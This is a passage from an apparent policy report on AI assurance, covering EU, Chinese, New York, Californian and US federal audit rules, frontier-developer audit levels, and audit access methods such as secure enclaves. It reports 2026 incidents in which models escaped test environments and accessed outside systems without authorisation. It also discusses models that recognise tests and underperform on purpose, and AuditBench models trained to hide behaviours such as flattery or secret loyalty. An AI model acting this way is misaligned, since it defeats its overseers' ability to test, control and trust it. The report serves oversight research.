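Someone who holds the narrow reading would order this list almost in reverse. A notified body satisfied with the vendor's test reports can approve a system without running it. If it does test the system, it can feed in X-rays and record the rankings without seeing the model's parameters, so the restriction in the fourth stage need not prevent a good accuracy test. The restriction would hinder an assessor who wanted to search the model's internal workings for a shortcut.

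If a system fails the requirement on training data, the notified body must refuse the certificate, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The X-ray tool could flag 97 per cent of urgent X-rays in a fair test and still be refused because of its training data. Refusal makes sense if the fault in the data concerns something other than performance, or if the test left out patients who were also missing from the training set. It is much harder to defend if a large, fresh test has already covered those patients, because the assessor would be using an indirect sign of poor performance to overrule a direct measurement.

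Notified bodies for medical devices expect to need data from elsewhere as well. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from their European association, Team-NB, asks for access to manufacturers' datasets in compliance with data protection law and, where necessary, access to independent, well-documented datasets for additional testing. With the vendor's files, an assessor could look for patients who appear in both the training and test sets. Independent X-rays would show whether the tool works on images the vendor did not choose.

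Under the original Article 43, the assessment of a medical device had to include the AI Act's requirements for the system, and the notified body had powers over data, tests and models. The Omnibus version, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends the assessment to the provider's quality management system. It also adds periodic audits, in which the notified body checks that the provider still follows that system and may test the AI system again. The notified body will therefore examine the X-ray vendor's release procedure, a check that a hospital needs if it signs a five-year contract.

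The Commission could later reduce the work again. By 2 August 2027 it has to specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the matching duties in the AI Act can be limited. The rules on medical devices already cover clinical evidence and quality management, so they may overlap considerably with the Act.

### When the EU rules apply, and the missing standards

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the vendor sells version 3.2 of the X-ray tool in 2027 and changes little afterwards, private clinics could keep using it for years without an assessment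 under the Act.

The EU postponed the dates partly because the standards were late. The Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), acknowledges that their lateness had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards matter because the Act is written mostly in general terms. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

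According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that a draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the final vote. Comments made during the enquiry would wait for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary.

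The only harmonised standard so far is EN 18286, on quality management, which gained that status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It gives the X-ray vendor a recognised way to show that its management meets Article 17, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide. The presumption of conformity doesn't extend to the quality of the training data or the accuracy of the tool.

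The Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists standards on risk management and trustworthiness as still under development. The draft on datasets, prEN 18284, defines measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence*. Until that standard is finished, a notified body must use its own judgement to decide whether the X-rays are "sufficiently representative", and two bodies could disagree. If the remaining standards are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has issued no common specifications, providers of biometric systems cannot choose self-assessment.

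The standard on management may have come first because companies have followed general quality management standards for decades, not because management matters most. By contrast, Jung and colleagues found that measuring representativeness still needs an expert's opinion.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave the EU more time. The new dates do leave the structure of the duties largely intact. It is hard to judge whether those duties are excessive before any provider has had to go through an assessment. For the same reason, there is no evidence yet from the Act that examining data and management as well as testing systems makes them safer than testing alone.

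### General-purpose models and the public summary

A hospital that buys an assistant to draft radiology reports depends on a model that another company trained for many purposes. The AI Act has applied separate duties to providers of these general-purpose models since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce serious risks. The Commission has not asked for harmonised standards on general-purpose models. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission instead refers providers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

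The summary follows a template from the European Commission. The provider names the main public datasets, describes data it licensed, collected from users or generated with other models, and lists the internet domains from which it took the most content. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes the Act's aim that the summary be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The summary is meant to protect trade secrets while helping people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, to enforce their rights.

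A newspaper can use such a summary to check whether its website was a major source. The hospital would learn much less, because a list of large domains is unlikely to show how many radiology reports the model was trained on, or how good they were. Under the Act's recitals, the AI Office should monitor whether providers meet these duties, but without checking the training data work by work for copyright. The summary is therefore a public statement that an outsider may be able to challenge, not an assessor's finding. It supports treating data as an object of assurance in their own right, because copyright holders have an interest in the data however well the model performs, but it is not evidence that data predict a model's behaviour.

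### China's samples of the training data

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent to use personal information where the law requires it. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but providers use it to prepare for filing.

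The standard applies numerical limits to the training data:

- Before collecting data from a source, the provider checks a sample. If more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful, the provider may not use the source.
- People then read at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the whole training set, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
- Software that looks for keywords and classifies content checks at least 10 per cent of the set, and at least 98 per cent of those items must be acceptable.

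The assessment also covers outputs. The provider asks the system at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The system must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer. The provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it.

The human check measures the overall share of unacceptable material well. The provider can have up to 160 failures among the 4,000 items checked. A training set in which 5 per cent of items were unacceptable would produce about 200 failures and almost never pass, while one with 3 per cent would produce about 120 and almost always pass. But if that second training set held a billion documents, 30 million of them would be unacceptable.

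Reading a random sample would probably miss rare material. If all the documents were equally long, a reader of 4,000 random items would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 that Souly and colleagues planted in their largest model's training text, and one bad item would not cause a failure anyway. The software check covers a tenth of the data, so it would almost certainly include some of the 250, but it would still have to recognise them.

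The standard defines "acceptable" by a list of 31 risks, which include political content that the state forbids, discrimination, breaches of commercial ethics and violations of other people's rights. A collection of X-ray reports could pass even if every diagnosis were wrong. China's rules show that a government can require a random sample of training data and set a pass mark for it. They do not show that such a sample predicts how a model will behave. Because the same assessment also tests outputs, nobody can attribute a service's good behaviour to the data check.

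### New York City's ratios for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 comes close to the narrow reading of AI assurance as model testing and certification. Since July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

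The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 120 men and 60 women. The selection rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. Under a long-standing US federal guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer could publish 0.67 and go on using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. For tools that give scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

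Anyone with the results can repeat this calculation without seeing the training data or the vendor's documents. But the ratio does not show whether the tool selects good candidates. A tool that picked 30 per cent of applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample and would be useless. The ratio also does not explain a gap. The 0.67 could come from a training set full of men's CVs, from a job advertisement that attracted different applicants, or from a requirement that has nothing to do with the work. The audit need not cover age or disability.

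Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search for the audits and notices of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer with no report may have broken the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided the law did not apply. Outsiders cannot tell which, so Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" instead of non-compliance.

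The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city department that enforces the law relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

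We can learn little from these failures about whether an audit of outputs is too narrow, because most of the employers studied had published no audit. A law that also required audits to cover training data would fail in the same way if employers could decide that it did not apply to them. In the EU, vendors of hiring tools will have to address data, documentation, accuracy and management, but will assess all of it themselves. New York requires an independent auditor, who can stop after calculating the ratios. A job applicant might reasonably want an independent auditor to examine everything on the EU's list.

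### California's disclosures about training data

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians. Separate state legislation deals with the safety of the most capable models.

The developer must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of items, and the dates of collection. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether it bought or licensed any of the data, how it cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. These disclosures cover many of the questions an assessor would ask first, but the law requires only a high-level summary, so a developer can state that its data include personal information without stating whose,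 or on what terms it got the data.

AB 2013 requires no test of the model. It provides for no assessor and no penalty of its own, though other consumer protection laws may allow someone to sue over a false statement. Nobody outside the company can check most of what a developer publishes under the law. Mahari and colleagues found that even public licence labels, which anyone can check against the creators' terms, are often wrong. The published information is useful mainly because it commits the developer to an account that a court or a journalist can later compare with other evidence.

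AB 2013 would probably not help the hospital with either of its purchases. The X-ray tool ranks images and generates nothing, so it falls outside the law. The assistant that drafts reports generates text, but the law covers systems for use by members of the public, and its definition of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff. If the vendor built the assistant on a model that the public can also use, the hospital could read that model's summary. It would have to use the contract to ask for information about the X-rays and reports that the vendor added.

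## How far should outside audits of frontier AI developers reach?

A hospital that buys an assistant to draft radiology reports can use its contract to question the vendor, but it has little influence over the company that trained the underlying model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine such companies using unpublished information from them. The proposal covers frontier AI developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. It does not cover hospitals and other organisations that only use the models.

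Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge an AI company as a whole, including its unreleased models, its computers and how it makes decisions. Some of the group work for organisations that test or certify AI, such as UL Solutions and AIUC, and so have a stake in more auditing.

They also argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has audited the frontier model it relies on. This argument is too strong for claims about accuracy, because the hospital can test the assistant on its own patients' images. It is more convincing for a claim that nobody has tampered with the model, because the hospital has no good way to check for tampering.

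### Abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about what they examined and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means judging a whole company from one part or a simplified picture of it. They describe four forms of this error.

- Portfolio blindness means auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer's public chatbot may have good safeguards while its own staff use an unreleased model with wider permissions.
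- Configuration drift means relying on results from a set-up that has since changed. The model may be the same, but the developer may have connected it to a new tool or loosened a filter.
- Non-compositional safety means that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to cause the same harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps.
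- Boundary mismatch means guarding the product better than the assets behind it. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the filters on the public version.

An auditor who examines a few more systems may still miss problems elsewhere in a developer's portfolio. Suppose a developer has 40 versions of its models in use, and two lack proper safeguards. An auditor who examines five at random has about a 24 per cent chance of including at least one of the two. If the developer chooses the five, it could leave out both.

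Incidents in 2026 support the case for auditing more than released products. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An auditor who examined only the public chatbots would have had no reason to inspect those environments.

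Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, about computing hardware and about governance. Hardware matters partly because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so a company that cannot account for how it used its chips may have trained a model the auditor does not know about. Evidence about governance, such as who wrote the company's documents and what incentives they had, helps the auditor decide how far to trust those documents.

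### Four levels of assurance

The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level adds to the access and methods of the level below it.

| Level | Duration | Access and methods | Evidence about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Auditors query several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off. They run their own tests, read selected documents and interview key staff. | The company's written statements about its training process |
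| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Auditors get partial access to the internals of key systems. They repeat some of the company's own tests, read records of decisions and interview staff in several departments. | Samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated computing power, and parts of the training data |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Auditors get full access to all models and may examine any system, process or decision. They monitor changes continuously. | The training data, with detailed logs backed by cryptographic proofs |
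| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, and test samples of hardware for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn rewards. | Logs across all the company's infrastructure, designed to reveal tampering |

AAL-1 resembles limited assurance in accounting. In an example from the paper, auditors report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They take the company's statements largely at face value, including those about training. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that people in some other fields would not call this an audit, but argue that it is still better than self-assessment.

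At AAL-2, auditors see some of the training records themselves. They could search their part of the training data for questions from the company's published tests. Finding any would be good evidence of contamination, but if they found none, the questions could still be in the rest of the data. The auditors also check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. They can expose carelessness, such as a company reporting only its most favourable results, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

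AAL-3 auditors can also read internal messages about safety and security. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security, without effect, months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AAL-1 auditor who asked a few key people about reporting lines could easily miss such a warning. An AAL-2 auditor might hear of it in a wider set of interviews, and an AAL-3 auditor could read any messages about it.

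AAL-4 is for cases where even a hostile party must be able to trust the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety standards.

In January 2026, they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and noted that auditors had already run pilots. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They tentatively estimated early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if large investments started soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

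The date for AAL-3 looks optimistic, partly because of the evidence it requires about training. Choi and colleagues' method for verifying training logs can miss modest amounts of hidden data and does not work for reinforcement learning. An AAL-3 auditor could read the logs and the data but would still struggle to prove that they describe all of a current model's training.

### The case for narrower tests

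Nessler and colleagues argue for statistical tests in certifying AI generally, not frontier developers specifically, but their argument applies here too. An auditor might choose one risk, such as the model writing working attacks on a certain class of software flaw, and draw 300 new tasks of that kind. If the model failed at all 300, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that its success rate on such tasks, using the same methods, was below about 1 per cent.

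Another auditor could repeat the procedure on the same model or on a competitor's. But two auditors who interviewed staff about safety culture might reach different verdicts, and neither could give a margin of error. Bogen sees the same advantage in specific assessments but does not argue that all assessments should be narrow.

A broad audit also needs agreement on what a safe company looks like, but CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports little agreement even about the key risks and how they might arise. Narrow tests are hard to get right too. CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

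Brundage and colleagues include tests at every level, and object only to treating the results as a verdict on the company. This objection is stronger for some kinds of abstraction error than for others. Regularly testing the version that customers use would catch much configuration drift. Testing a complete agent instead of the bare model would reveal many unsafe combinations, and the Singapore pilot tested applications in this way. Neither kind of test requires an audit of the whole company.

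Model tests cannot fix portfolio blindness, because nobody can test a model without knowing that it exists. An auditor needs records of which models the company has trained and where they run. Auditors also need to examine the company to detect poor protection of the weights, since a model gives the same answers whether or not someone could steal it. A defender of narrow tests could leave weight security to ordinary security auditors, which would work if their audit covered the systems that store the weights. A buyer would have to check that it did.

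Fresh or private questions can stop a developer from training a model to pass a test, but the model could still recognise that it is being tested. AAL-2 auditors would therefore also use their access to the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance.

The four AALs combine confidence with breadth, whereas the accountants' levels concern only confidence in the conclusion, however narrow the subject. A year of exhaustive tests of one model for one risk could justify great confidence about that risk, but would not reach AAL-3 because the auditors had not examined the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area, provided that audits together cover the whole company. A buyer who cares about one risk should therefore check the exact claim that the auditors tested, as well as the level.

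### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

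1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
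4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

The accord covers an organisation's controls as well as its models, and training as well as deployment. But it gives the external auditor a smaller task than Brundage and colleagues propose. An auditor could report that a company's monitoring works as designed without testing the models or judging whether the design is good enough.

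The commitments are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open making the measures law later. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

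The accord set no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, with SpaceX, which owns xAI, taking part. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
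| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

It is still unclear what the auditor will examine. The September accord refers to assessing controls. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Assessing controls could mean checking how a company runs its own tests, while monitoring model safety could mean testing each new model. One company might hire an accountancy firm and another a testing laboratory, and both could claim to have kept their promise.

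The auditor also needs criteria. The companies will write the minimum standards for their own controls, but they don't have to set them until a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. An auditor can use that month to plan, but a firm that helps write the standards would later be checking its own work. Stan points out that there is also no deadline for finishing the audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from rules that favour accredited firms. The complaint is still reasonable, because without such rules two companies can make the same promise and get very different audits. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement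 of the whole system.

As reported, neither the accord nor the December commitments specify the level of assurance, which models the auditor must cover, whether the auditor must have access to training logs or data, or whether the findings must be published. A three-week AAL-1 audit of one chatbot might therefore satisfy both, even though it would miss the internal test environments where several of the 2026 incidents began.

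### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53 became law exactly a year before the companies signed the accord. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, along with transparency reports that include information on third-party evaluations. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models, requires developers to commission an outside audit.

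Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). As of June 2026, the legislature had passed the bill and the governor was expected to sign it soon.

Another proposal would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI developers under public supervision. In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom, a non-profit that has campaigned for IVOs, writes that Fathom developed the idea and argues that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

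The version Fathom promoted in the states in 2025 was voluntary. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes panels that would test and certify AI models and applications, with some legal immunity for companies that showed they met safety standards. This is fairly close to the narrow reading of AI assurance as model testing and certification. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, followed this approach. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the sponsor of SB 813 was amending it to work alongside AB 1405 and set standards for third-party assessments.

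The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would make IVO audits compulsory. IAPP's *A view from DC* says large developers would need an audit every six months from a specialised, state-licensed IVO. According to the policy consultancy ML Strategies, the draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development.

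| Measure | Is an outside assessment compulsory? | What would assessors examine? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, but developers must report on third-party evaluations | Whatever the developer and evaluator agree |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Whatever the developer and evaluator agree |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | The developer |
| IVO model promoted in 2025 | No | Models and applications |
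| Great American AI Act, June draft | Yes, every six months | The developer |
| White House accord | Promised, but not legally required | The developer's internal controls |

Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance once or twice a year, so a six-monthly audit would suit it. That is too infrequent for filters and connected tools, which a developer can change the day after an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring for these, with extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident.

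The June draft would also give IVOs a liability shield. The shield could encourage firms to take on difficult audits, but it would also give them less reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection only for auditors who follow established best practice, and a separate body that can withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Without similar safeguards, an IVO could miss an obvious problem and face few consequences.

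Obernolte and Trahan's later bill also treats the organisation as relevant to safety. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a developer's frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. An assessor checking whether a developer followed such a framework would have to look at how people worked as well as what the model did.

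Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the new version, which sets no binding federal safety standards, with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three is law. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a model kept for internal use might go unchecked. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they would be more likely to learn of such models.

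## What access and cost does a wider scope require?

A government evaluator who worked inside an AI company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could see far more than an auditor who can only type questions into a chatbot. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort an assessor's access into four kinds:

- Black-box access lets the assessor choose inputs and see the outputs.
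- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible answer.
- White-box access is unrestricted. The assessor can read the model's weights, watch its internal activity and train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: documents, source code, training data, details of deployment and the developer's own test findings.

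### What each kind of access lets an assessor conclude

Black-box access is enough to run the hospital's test on 3,000 urgent X-rays and to bound the tool's miss rate from the results. Casper and colleagues accept that such tests are useful, but object that black-box testers tend to miss failures that ordinary cases don't trigger, and can't study a model separately from the filters around it.

With white-box access, an assessor can calculate which small changes to an X-ray would push the tool hardest towards a wrong ranking, instead of guessing. The assessor can also search the model's internal activity for information about a patient's sex. Finding none would be stronger evidence that the tool ignores sex than similar rankings for men and women, although *SHORTKIT-ML* found that methods for such searches often disagree. The assessor can also train a language model on a few harmful examples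 to find out whether the developer removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse.

Outside-the-box access can reveal a bad decision before its effects are obvious. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes how Facebook, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking formula could have asked the company to justify the weighting much earlier.

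The table shows the access each of the three readings of AI assurance requires. The access in the last row falls outside the four kinds because the hospital, not the vendor, controls it.

| Access | What an assessor of the X-ray tool could do | Claim it helps to judge | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit X-rays and record the rankings | Accuracy, overall and in subgroups | Narrow |
| Grey-box | Also see the score behind each ranking | The same, often with fewer cases | Narrow |
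| White-box | Search the model for shortcuts and weak spots | Whether accuracy is likely to hold on unusual images | Narrow |
| Outside-the-box: data and documents | Read contracts, the training index and test logs | Lawful data and accurate documents | Extended |
| Outside-the-box: organisation | Read change records and interview the vendor's staff | Whether the vendor will test the next version properly | Wide |
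| The ward | Watch radiologists work and follow patients' outcomes | Safe use | Wide |

White-box access lets an assessor examine a model in more depth, down to every weight, but it does not extend the assessment beyond the model. For example, a vendor could grant full white-box access without showing anyone its consent forms.

### Is it worth looking inside the model?

Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for an audit, because only the finished model provides conclusive evidence of how the system behaves. A black-box test also works on any design, which makes it easier to standardise. They think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process.

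They disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. They accept that black-box tests cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and they would add other kinds of access when the claim requires it. They decide how much access is needed by treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor first sets the claim and the acceptable rate of wrong conclusions, then works out what evidence the test needs.

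Later experiments weaken the case for white-box tools, at least for now. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each version and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. A black-box tool performed best, raising this to 58 per cent. It used a helper model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue. White-box tools helped with some of the easier targets, but one meant to steer the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

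Part of the problem was that the agent used good clues poorly, so a skilled person might get more from the same tools. *Pando* (2026) also found that black-box questioning did at least as well as every white-box method when models explained their behaviour faithfully. An auditor who suspects a model of hiding something cannot assume its explanations are faithful.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that white-box methods have found harmful behaviour in openly available models that black-box tests missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

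Access to documents and staff has improved faster. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks. In 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on unpublished material and concluded that the risk report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. A black-box test could not have produced this finding, because the fault was in the argument.

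People use the names for these kinds of access inconsistently. Casper and colleagues class further training of the model as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put most of it under grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access. A buyer who reads that an audit was "white-box" should therefore ask what access the auditors had.

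### What assessors need and why companies withhold it

The UK government lists five kinds of information that an assessor may need:

- the requirements that set the limits of what the system does and how people may use it;
- its inputs, such as training data, and its outputs;
- the algorithm that generated the model, and the model's parameters;
- arrangements for oversight and change, including monitoring, updates and repairs after deployment;
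- documents that describe how the organisation manages and governs the system.

The list does not include records of effects on people, such as how long patients waited for a diagnosis. Few assessments need all five kinds of information, and some need only documents.

Companies have several reasons to refuse assessors access. Training data and methods may be trade secrets, and Cen and Alur consider the training procedure the most valuable of these. X-rays and other personal records raise privacy problems. Companies that do not know what an assessor needs may fear handing over too much and exposing their systems to attack. The UK government says that some companies prioritise delivery, do not realise that their systems pose risks, or have never recorded the information in a form they could share.

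The security worry has some basis. Charnock and colleagues note that people can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it gives to its answers. Even with only black-box access, an outsider could in theory reconstruct a model by making enough queries. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues suggest capping the number of queries for this reason in *Auditing AI*.

Casper and colleagues suspect that companies also limit auditors' access because an audit can expose poor performance or careless management, which may damage a company's reputation and make it legally liable. They think companies can manage the risk of leaks with confidentiality contracts, remote tools that keep the weights on the developer's servers, and secure rooms on site. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. They also argue that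 a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

### Running a check without taking a copy

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Suppose the hospital wants to test the tool on X-rays that the vendor must not see, and the vendor will not hand over the tool. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that would work as follows:

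1. The hospital and the vendor write the software for the test. Each can give the other a fake version of its files, so that the software fits the real ones.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud company's machine. The chip creates a new key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
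4. The hospital uploads the X-rays and the vendor uploads the tool, both through encrypted connections. The test runs only after both have approved it.
5. The enclave releases the agreed result, such as the number of urgent X-rays flagged, and shuts down. The key disappears with it.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that it is not colluding with the cloud company. They also have to read the software carefully, because the chip would sign even a program that secretly copied the X-rays. If part of the code is a trade secret, its owner can hide that part, provided the enclave confirms that the hidden code uses only approved operations that cannot send data out.

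The same method could also check data. The vendor could upload its index of training patients, and the software could count how many also appear in the hospital's test set, without either side seeing the other's list. But the enclave could not show that the vendor had trained the tool on the patients in that index. Showing that would require a proof of training data.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers investigated the video platform Dailymotion using its private records of what users were shown. They used PySyft-style controlled access from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose.

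### From stand-ins to a real model

In 2024, OpenMined tried a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither Anthropic nor the institute put its secrets at risk. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests.

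A researcher wrote the evaluation using fake files, both organisations reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot showed that two organisations could approve and run a shared test, and that people's time was the main constraint.

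In the pilot, the researcher could see the model's whole design, which a company would normally want to hide. The pilot also did not use a cluster of chips, which a large model would need. The timing of messages between chips in a cluster might leak information. Participants found the security details hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

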